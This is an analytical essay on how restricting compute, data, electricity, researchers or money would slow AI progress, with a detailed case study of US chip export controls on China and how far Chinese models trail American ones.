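The update also changed how the model handles training, which matters when a government cuts compute instead of freezing it. Suppose a company has put 100 units of compute into its best model, and a cut leaves it only 10 units a year for further training. Over the next year, its algorithms become twice as efficient. The usual formula multiplies all the compute by the latest efficiency, which gives 110 × 2 = 220 units of effective compute. This assumes that the new methods also improve training finished before they were invented. If they improve only the new training, the total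 is at most 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 units.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses the corrected version to compare a tenfold cut in compute with a freeze. In the median simulation, a company whose compute is cut to a tenth and held there takes about six times as long between milestones as one whose compute is frozen at its old level, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Neither company's compute is growing, so the sixfold slowdown is in addition to any delay from the freeze itself.

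A rough formula explains why the answer is less than ten. Let n be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. The slowdown settles at

N = (n × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

If n is 2.5 and β is 1, N is 5. When ideas get harder to find very quickly, N approaches 10, because algorithms hardly improve and raw compute determines the pace. When ideas don't get harder to find at all, N falls to n. The model assumes that a company can keep improving the AI it already has. If some advances require training a new AI from scratch, the cut would slow progress further.

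Such results depend on the guesses that go into them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in an earlier version of the AI Futures Model, and found that one of them, which describes whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The newer version depends less on that parameter because it can also base the forecast on how much AI speeds up programmers or on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Their agreement supports the forecast of when the milestone would arrive without a freeze. It is weaker evidence about the effect of losing compute, which the model estimates from a poll of AI researchers on how much their progress depends on compute.

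### What builds up during a restraint

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would only store up progress for later. The unused capacity that builds up is called an overhang, and releasing it suddenly might be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have less time to test each new model and adapt to it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a fast jump would happen only if the restraint ended suddenly or companies found a way round it, and if they could then catch up with where they would have been. If they resume at the old rate, a two-year pause delays everything by two years and causes no jump.

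Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what was missing. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a partial answer. At roughly that scale, the 2017 Transformer accounted for nearly all the efficiency gain they could explain, and later improvements for only about a factor of ten in compute. This favours catching up, because a team with the chips in 2018 would already have had the most important idea. But the comparison leaves out the data and the years of practice in running thousands of chips together, which that team would have lacked.

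Chips are the most obvious resource that can build up during a freeze. Money can also build up if companies keep earning it from the models they already sell, as can research ideas that cannot be tested at full size, some of which will work. The rapid growth of AI since 2022 may itself have come from such a buildup, or overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text were available for training. Developers drew on both, but still took about four years to increase computing capacity for AI more than a hundredfold.

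A company coming out of a freeze would face similar limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather pay for a thousandfold expansion in steps of about tenfold, checking the results of each before funding the next. Bigger projects also take longer to plan and build. If each step took 18 months, the three steps would take four and a half years. Engineers also learn from each step, and AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better for a team that did one of 10^27 the year before.

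A freeze would also weaken some of the forces that build up the stocks. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and help with research. If models stop improving, investors have less reason to pay for new data centres, and fewer chips will be waiting when the freeze ends. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* said that today's AI models finance the build-up of chips. AI Impacts concludes that a full catch-up is unrealistic and that the outcome would fall between the two simple cases, but does not know where.

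History is little help in predicting what would follow a compute freeze. Japan gave up guns for two centuries and then industrialised within decades, but it could copy countries that had never stopped. After a worldwide freeze on AI, there would be no leading country to copy. A country that froze alone could later buy or imitate what others had developed, but it would lose whatever lead it had.

### Capping training runs and capping chips

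The size of an overhang depends mostly on what a government restricts. If it limits only the size of training runs, companies can go on buying chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. When the limit ends, they can combine those chips for one very large run. If the government stops the production of new AI chips, companies will have much less additional computing power to use when the restriction ends.

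Suppose the largest training runs would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, and a restraint holds them at today's size for three years. Without the restraint, they would have become 91 times as large (4.5^3). The table shows how much of this increase a company could make up at once when the restraint ends, if its largest run uses the same share of the world's chips as before. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate of current growth.

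| What happens to chips during the three years | Largest run possible at the end, relative to today | Remaining delay in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity keeps doubling every nine months | 16 | 1.2 years |
| Factories keep making chips at today's rate | 3.8 | 2.1 years |
| Factories make no new AI chips | 1 | 3 years |

In the first row, the chips that built up make up for well over half of the lost growth, and a three-year cap delays training compute by little more than a year. These delays are minimums because they assume that companies can immediately use all the new chips for one run. As the middle row shows, capping production does not freeze the stock of chips. Chips last for years, so the stock keeps growing even when production does not, and only a halt to new chips holds it constant.

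The two restraints also affect algorithms differently. Under a cap on training runs, experimental compute can keep growing, so in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms keep improving at their full rate and the time horizon keeps about 42% of its growth. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the true figure would be lower, because some algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs. A halt to new chips limits both terms in the equation, so progress slows along the curve in the freeze calculation.

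Halting production of AI chips would still leave an overhang of factory capacity. Second Thoughts notes that chip factories can easily switch to new designs, which is partly how the supply of AI chips grew so quickly after 2022. If manufacturers spent a three-year halt making phone chips on the same machines, they could switch back when it ended. To prevent a rapid recovery, governments would have to restrict factory construction too. They could also tax compute or otherwise make it more expensive. AI Impacts thinks the overhang argument clearly does not apply to higher prices, presumably because they lead companies to buy fewer chips, not to leave them idle.

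### How fast a jump could be

The largest estimates of a jump are for a plan that would deliberately build more chips during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a software-driven acceleration about five times as fast. An acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033 (5², or 25 times as fast), and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

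The people who drew up the plan know about this danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of them, argues that extra compute is useful because it would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. It also cites an estimated chance of about 50% that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. With odds like those, the size of the possible jump is an important drawback. Forethought prefers to restrict hardware first, partly because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that people already depended on.

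The figure of less than a day is not believable. It extrapolates from the estimated effect of a tenfold change in compute to a 10,000-fold change, and some steps in research take time however many chips are available. One commenter replied to Forethought that if an experiment takes a week, more compute lets researchers run more experiments at once but doesn't give them each result sooner. This objection is weaker for the two-week figure, since a 100-fold increase in compute would allow many experiments to finish sooner. An acceleration lasting a few months would still leave governments much less time to respond than one lasting a year.

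The danger of a jump depends as much on how the restraint ends as on how long it lasts. A cap may end suddenly because a government lets it expire, a court strikes it down, or politicians repeal it out of fear of a rival's progress. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end from the beginning, for example with a ceiling that rises gradually. In the first row of the table, companies could do training runs 16 times as large on the day the cap ended. If the ceiling instead rose fourfold a year, they would need two years to reach that size, and their training runs would grow no faster than before the restraint.

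## Restricting data, electricity, money or researchers

Limits on chips and training runs affect compute, but AI progress also depends on data, electricity, researchers and money, which courts, city councils, immigration officials and investors can restrict. Data has been the easiest of these for developers to replace, usually within about one generation of models. Replacing a grid connection takes one to three years, and replacing a strong research team takes longer. Money is the hardest to replace, because a general fall in investment would reduce every other input at once. Ranking money as harder to replace than researchers is a judgement, since nobody has yet cut the whole AI industry off from either.

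### Data

Developers need text for pretraining, and tasks for models to attempt during reinforcement learning. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the stock of usable text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Meta had just trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and developers split it equally between larger models and more data, they will use 2.1 times as much data each year. A developer who used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would then reach 300 trillion in 2028.

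Developers can stretch that stock in several ways. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text. Models can also write training text. A model trained only on the output of earlier models gradually loses the rarer parts of language, but developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human writing.

A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so a model can learn from millions of its own attempts without human-written examples. Developers build practice environments, such as a broken program with a set of tests that a correct repair will pass. The attempts use a lot of compute, so replacing human examples this way makes developers more dependent on chips. Where no computer can judge the answer, as in much of medicine and law, companies pay experts to write tasks and grade the results.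 Mercor, which recruits such experts, was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025. That is little compared with what chips cost, but experts work slowly, and for some skills it takes months to find out whether a decision was right.

Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a shortage of good data to hold AI back. They also cite a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues argued that data will not become a bottleneck, because most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. The study's evidence comes from years when new text was plentiful, so the argument may not hold once new text is scarce.

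Courts could create a shortage of training data sooner. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Days later, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, but wrote that training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. By the summer of 2026, the company was spending that much on chips and data centres every two weeks.

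If higher courts adopted that second view, developers would have to buy licences or train on other text. Some already buy licences, and in 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year. In 2025 a group of academic and non-profit researchers trained a small model using only public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of the same size, with similar compute. This suggests a setback of perhaps two years for models of that size, though a larger model would run out of free text sooner.

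A developer can also train somewhere with looser rules. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to permit most training on protected works. But the European Union expects anyone who sells a general-purpose model in its market to respect European copyright, wherever the training took place. For a company that wants European customers, a rule on sales is harder to escape by moving than a rule on training.

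### Electricity

Electricity has no substitute, but developers can get it from somewhere other than the local grid. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* attributes the bottleneck to slow grid connections, not a lack of energy. Before anything large joins the grid, operators must work out how power flows will change and whether the system needs upgrading. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, but 55 months by 2023.

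State and local governments have added their own limits. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the law firm Foley (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas called for an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects could face delays but many others fell outside the directive.

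Voters have mostly supported limits on data centres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that voters had favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided in 2026 up to 4 November. The following week, Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one there.

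Opposition has stopped many data center projects, but estimates of the total differ. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers cancelled about $130 billion of American projects between July and September after sustained local opposition. Heatmap considers this an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion in the same quarter.

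Neither figure shows how much less computing capacity developers will build, because a company refused in one county can try the next, and many projects would have failed anyway. Requests for grid connections in Texas came to an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), about sixteen times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

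Developers who can't get a grid connection increasingly build their own gas plants. By October 2026 they had announced more than 115 GW of such plants in the United States, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 GW was running, but another 15.8 GW was under construction. Together these equal more than two-thirds of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reported that the capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, and that Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers.

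On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but developers pay for it because waiting for a grid connection can cost them even more. Suppose a 1 GW data centre costs $40 billion, mostly for chips, and lasts five years, so that it costs roughly $8 billion a year. Running constantly, it would use about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $530 million at $60 each. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost by about 6%, while waiting a year for the grid would leave the chips idle for a fifth of their working life.

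The plants' emissions also harm other people. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that if developers built and ran every announced plant, the extra emissions would equal 10% of the American power sector's 2025 emissions. Plants meant to be temporary may also keep running after the data centers connect to the grid.

Developers can build a gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but if data centres themselves are banned, they have to build elsewhere. Amazon is planning a 7.6 GW off-grid data centre in West Texas, and Microsoft is working with Chevron on one of about 2 GW some 30 miles away, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). Developers also don't need one site large enough for a whole training run, because they can split a run between several. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already done this.

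Developers can also move abroad. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers built them across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. But *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that many other places now have moratoria, so a developer who moves to avoid one may face another. A national moratorium in the United States, which some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives want, would be much harder to escape than New York's, because the country has most of the world's AI computing capacity and developers would need years to build as much elsewhere.

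### Researchers

AI agents do a growing share of the routine work in AI research, but companies still compete for the few people who are best at deciding what to try. In 2025 Meta offered some of them packages worth $100 million or more. Employers can use contracts that forbid researchers from joining a rival, though California courts won't enforce these. Governments can refuse researchers visas or stop them from leaving the country.

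A company with plenty of chips can still fail for lack of the right staff. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built two enormous data centres in record time but kept losing key people. Second Thoughts reports that xAI could not make use of the first data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. xAI could not replace the researchers with chips, but a company with stronger staff could still use those chips.

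The economist Fabian Waldinger compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing facilities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and some departments lost more than half of their scientists while others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs wrecked some university buildings and missed others, largely by chance, because the crews were aiming at cities rather than laboratories. Neither loss depended on how well a department was doing, so later differences in output can reasonably count as effects of the losses.

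Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, followed the publications of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments until 1980. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings to bombing reduced it by only 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments differed.) The bombed departments had recovered by about 1960, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing an eminent scientist did the most harm, partly because departments without such people found it harder to hire good researchers afterwards.

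This is strong evidence that a research group can take decades to recover from losing its best members, but weaker evidence that AI companies need researchers more than chips. A mathematician in 1944 could work without special equipment, while an AI researcher can't test most ideas without chips. The two losses also differed in how long they lasted, since West Germany rebuilt its universities with public money but most of the dismissed scientists never came back.

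The world lost much less than the departments did, because many of these scientists kept working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger later found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry where German Jewish émigrés worked. Visa limits can also shift work to other countries. The economist Britta Glennon found that when the United States cut visas for skilled workers in 2004, multinational companies hired more people at their offices abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China.

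AI researchers can move even faster within one country. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board reinstated him. If they had all left, OpenAI might have taken years to recover, but the field would have lost perhaps a few months while they settled in. To reduce the supply of researchers everywhere, governments would have to agree on which kinds of work to forbid, since they can't easily stop people from thinking about AI in a country that welcomes them.

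### Money

The largest American technology companies will spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap. Most of them have profitable older businesses, but the cash from those businesses no longer covers all of the spending. Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, and in February 2026 it told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Amazon has to make up the difference from savings, borrowing or faster growth.

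Their plans also depend on younger companies that rely more on investors. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of signed business it had yet to deliver, about 45% of it for OpenAI. The next month OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power or chips to OpenAI, so some of their money will return to them as sales. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI, Microsoft could have data centres that its largest customer couldn't pay for.

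A company that loses one investor can look for another. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI developers. A year later, the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax raised more than $1 billion between them by selling shares in Hong Kong. That replaced some foreign capital, but it was far less than OpenAI has raised.

A company that can easily substitute one input for another is protected from losing one of them, but shifting money between inputs would not make up for a fall in investment everywhere. With half its budget, the company could buy more chips by hiring fewer people, but at unchanged prices it could afford only half as much overall.

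If spending on AI fell, prices would probably fall too, which would limit the effect on research. Nvidia's products cost it roughly a quarter of what it charges for them. If a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, Nvidia could halve the price and still earn $10,000 on each one. A customer with half the money could then buy as many chips as before. Top researchers earn far more than they could in most other jobs, so many would accept a pay cut before leaving the field. At first, a fall in spending might therefore reduce profits and salaries more than it reduces AI research.

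A deep enough funding cut does stop research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI research for the British government, which then ended support at all but a few universities. The government did not fund the field substantially again until 1983, when it feared that Japan was getting ahead. British researchers had no large private funders during that time. AI companies now have paying customers, so losing investors would slow their expansion but probably not close the strongest ones.

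Governments cannot precisely control how much investment falls. Higher taxes on data centres or stricter limits on lending could discourage it, but investors might barely respond or all leave at once. Anything companies had already built would also remain. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt when investors withdrew in 2001 and 2002. Other companies bought the cables cheaply and used them for years. Chips wear out and go out of date much sooner than cable, so buyers after an AI crash would have to use them quickly.

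## Chip export controls as a test of blocking one input

American chip export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on blocking one input to AI. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep Chinese developers short of chips, while those developers have had good researchers, plenty of electricity and much of the same published text as their American rivals. If those inputs can replace compute, Chinese models should have kept pace. The experiment is messy, though, because the American government kept changing the rules.

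### Four years of rules and reversals

| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Effectively banned sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and of machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need |
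| January 2025 | Announced limits on chip sales to most of the world (the AI Diffusion Rule), which a new administration dropped in May without enforcing them |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker chip for China, then allowed it again in July |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which does more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20 |
| November 2026 | Required licences to supply chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

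The United States restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips to try to block the most obvious replacement, chips made in China. But the ban on chips had gaps. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and was slower only at exchanging data with other chips, so until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally stock up on chips nearly as good as the banned ones. The Chinese government has added to the shortage by discouraging companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale. Second Thoughts notes that the government also forbids companies to use imported chips when a domestic alternative exists, even an inferior one.

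### More efficient training

The best-documented attempt to train a model with fewer chips is DeepSeek's V3, which the company described in detail in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. V3 matched or beat that model on most tests.

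Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design that used only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, because the links between them were slow. This last change responded directly to the American rules, much as Lancashire's inventors adapted machines to Indian cotton.

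DeepSeek valued the chip time at $5.6 million. Newspapers often repeated this as the cost of the model, though the company had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

American developers were also becoming more efficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was about what the industry's trend of falling costs would predict. Second Thoughts also says the Chinese advantage in efficiency is exaggerated, because the big American laboratories have been cutting the cost of a given level of capability tenfold a year. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, compared the cost of running DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This advantage is real but far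 too small to make up for a severe shortage of chips.

The side with fewer chips can close the gap in compute through better algorithms only if it improves its algorithms faster than its rivals do. DeepSeek made this harder for itself by publishing its methods, which American companies could then use on many more chips.

### Chips from other sources

Chinese companies have also looked for more compute. Huawei, an electronics company, designs the leading Chinese AI chips. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, if Nvidia's grows faster. The comparison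 leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress their weakness. But it is well known that Chinese chip factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits and struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad until November 2026, because American law covered the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Nobody has published a total for how much compute Chinese companies rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets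 out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. The rule is too recent to have affected any model.

Smugglers have also supplied many chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each server held eight chips and cost between $300,000 and $400,000, the case involved 50,000 to 67,000 chips. Enforcement can be slow. ABC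 News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

Cases of companies renting or smuggling American chips show how hard it is for a government to keep a small, valuable product away from determined buyers. They don't show that researchers or algorithms can replace compute, because these companies are still using it. Smuggling is risky and expensive, so the cases also suggest that Chinese companies think other inputs are a poor replacement.

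### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also save compute through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American models whose training other companies have already paid for. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the output of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

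The most detailed official accusation is the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (September 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, allegedly through intermediaries known as transfer stations, which disguised where the requests came from. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company took.

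Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The mistake doesn't refute the general charge, which Anthropic had supported in February 2026 when it reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though it attributed only about 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

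Billions of tokens are few compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek first trained V3 on. Distilled text matters more in later training, when a model can learn a skill from a few good examples. Reuters describes one project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages, then used them to further train one of Alibaba's models.

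Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why distillation cannot fully replace chips. The security agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used that data only late in training. By then it must already have done most of the work on the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as by far the largest model that anyone can download. Training a model that large takes a lot of chips, even with good distillation data.

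People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave. Training the same Chinese model with and without American models' outputs would show how much distillation helps, but nobody has published such a comparison.

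### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table gives Epoch's estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind, along with several measurements of individual models. The figures for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese models | Basis of comparison | Lag behind American models |
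|---|---|---|
| Best available since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests, all subjects | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests, hacking only | 4 months |

The two figures for V4 Pro differ because they come from different tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 97%, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can prepare for a public test, even without meaning to, and an easy test hides differences between strong models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so its eight-month estimate is more reliable.

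These problems also affect the claim that China has nearly caught up. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Converting that difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. When the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every seven months, a model seven months behind could complete tasks half as long. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model with the same lag could complete tasks only about a quarter as long.

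Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse poor results or to get permission to import chips, but Lin complained specifically about a lack of compute for experiments.

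A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for many customers. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses, from start-ups to very large companies, were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as capable as frontier models. The chairmen admit that much of this use is hard to track. Second Thoughts had judged in the spring that Chinese models were winning few customers outside certain niches, so either adoption grew quickly or earlier observers had missed it.

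The chairmen also conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Although that lag was nearly six months, anyone can download Z.ai's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. A lag long enough to keep a commercial lead may give defenders too little time to repair the software that such a model can attack.

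### What each side has to explain

Chinese models have come within months of the frontier despite the ban, and some people take this as evidence that the controls failed. They still have to explain why no Chinese model has taken the lead, and why companies keep smuggling and renting American chips if they can do without them. They might answer that a delay of seven months is too short to matter. They may be right, but they would then be accepting that the controls may have caused a delay and questioning only its value.

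People who think the controls worked, as Anthropic does, have to show that Chinese models would otherwise be closer. American companies started ahead and have had far more money, which may explain their lead. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules, so it doesn't show how far behind Chinese models were before them. Anthropic also has to explain why Chinese models stayed so close if the gap in compute is as large as it believes. It says smuggling, renting and distillation made up much of the difference.

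The size of the lag is less puzzling than it looks, because AI has been progressing so fast. Suppose that both countries have the same algorithms and that effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year in both, the rate calculated earlier. If American developers have R times as much compute, the Chinese lag is

lag in years = ln R / ln 13.5.

Anthropic cites an estimate that American developers would have about 11 times as much compute as Chinese developers if the US government tightened its export controls. That ratio implies a lag of about eleven months, and a seven-month lag implies a ratio of about 4.6. These figures are rough because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one company uses for one model. But they show that a large shortage of chips can produce a lag of less than a year, so a short lag is not evidence that chips are easy to replace.

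By the same formula, the lag stays at eleven months if Chinese compute stays at an eleventh of the American amount, but lengthens every year if Chinese compute stops growing. So far the controls' effect has been closer to the first case, because Chinese companies have kept adding chips, legally or illegally.

Anthropic predicts that the United States could have a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if it ends illicit access to chips and models. By the formula, a two-year lead would require American developers to have 182 times as much compute. Anthropic expects a smaller compute advantage to be enough because companies with more compute can also find better algorithms and their AI agents will increasingly do the research. The November rule will help test this prediction. If it removes most rented compute and the lag stays at about seven months, Chinese developers will have found good substitutes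 or other ways to get chips. If the lag grows well beyond a year, compute will look much harder to replace, though some of the growth could come from American companies' other advantages.

### What a follower gets from the leader

The controls apply to countries that trail the United States in AI, while the United States itself has kept developing the technology at full speed. They may have delayed Chinese models, but they haven't delayed the first appearance of any capability, because American companies have reached each one first. To learn how much a chip shortage delays the technology itself, we would need to see what happens when the leading country is short of chips too.

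Chinese developers have relied on America's lead. They use American models to write training examples, read research published by American companies, and learn from each new release which ideas are worth copying, as DeepSeek did with o1. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

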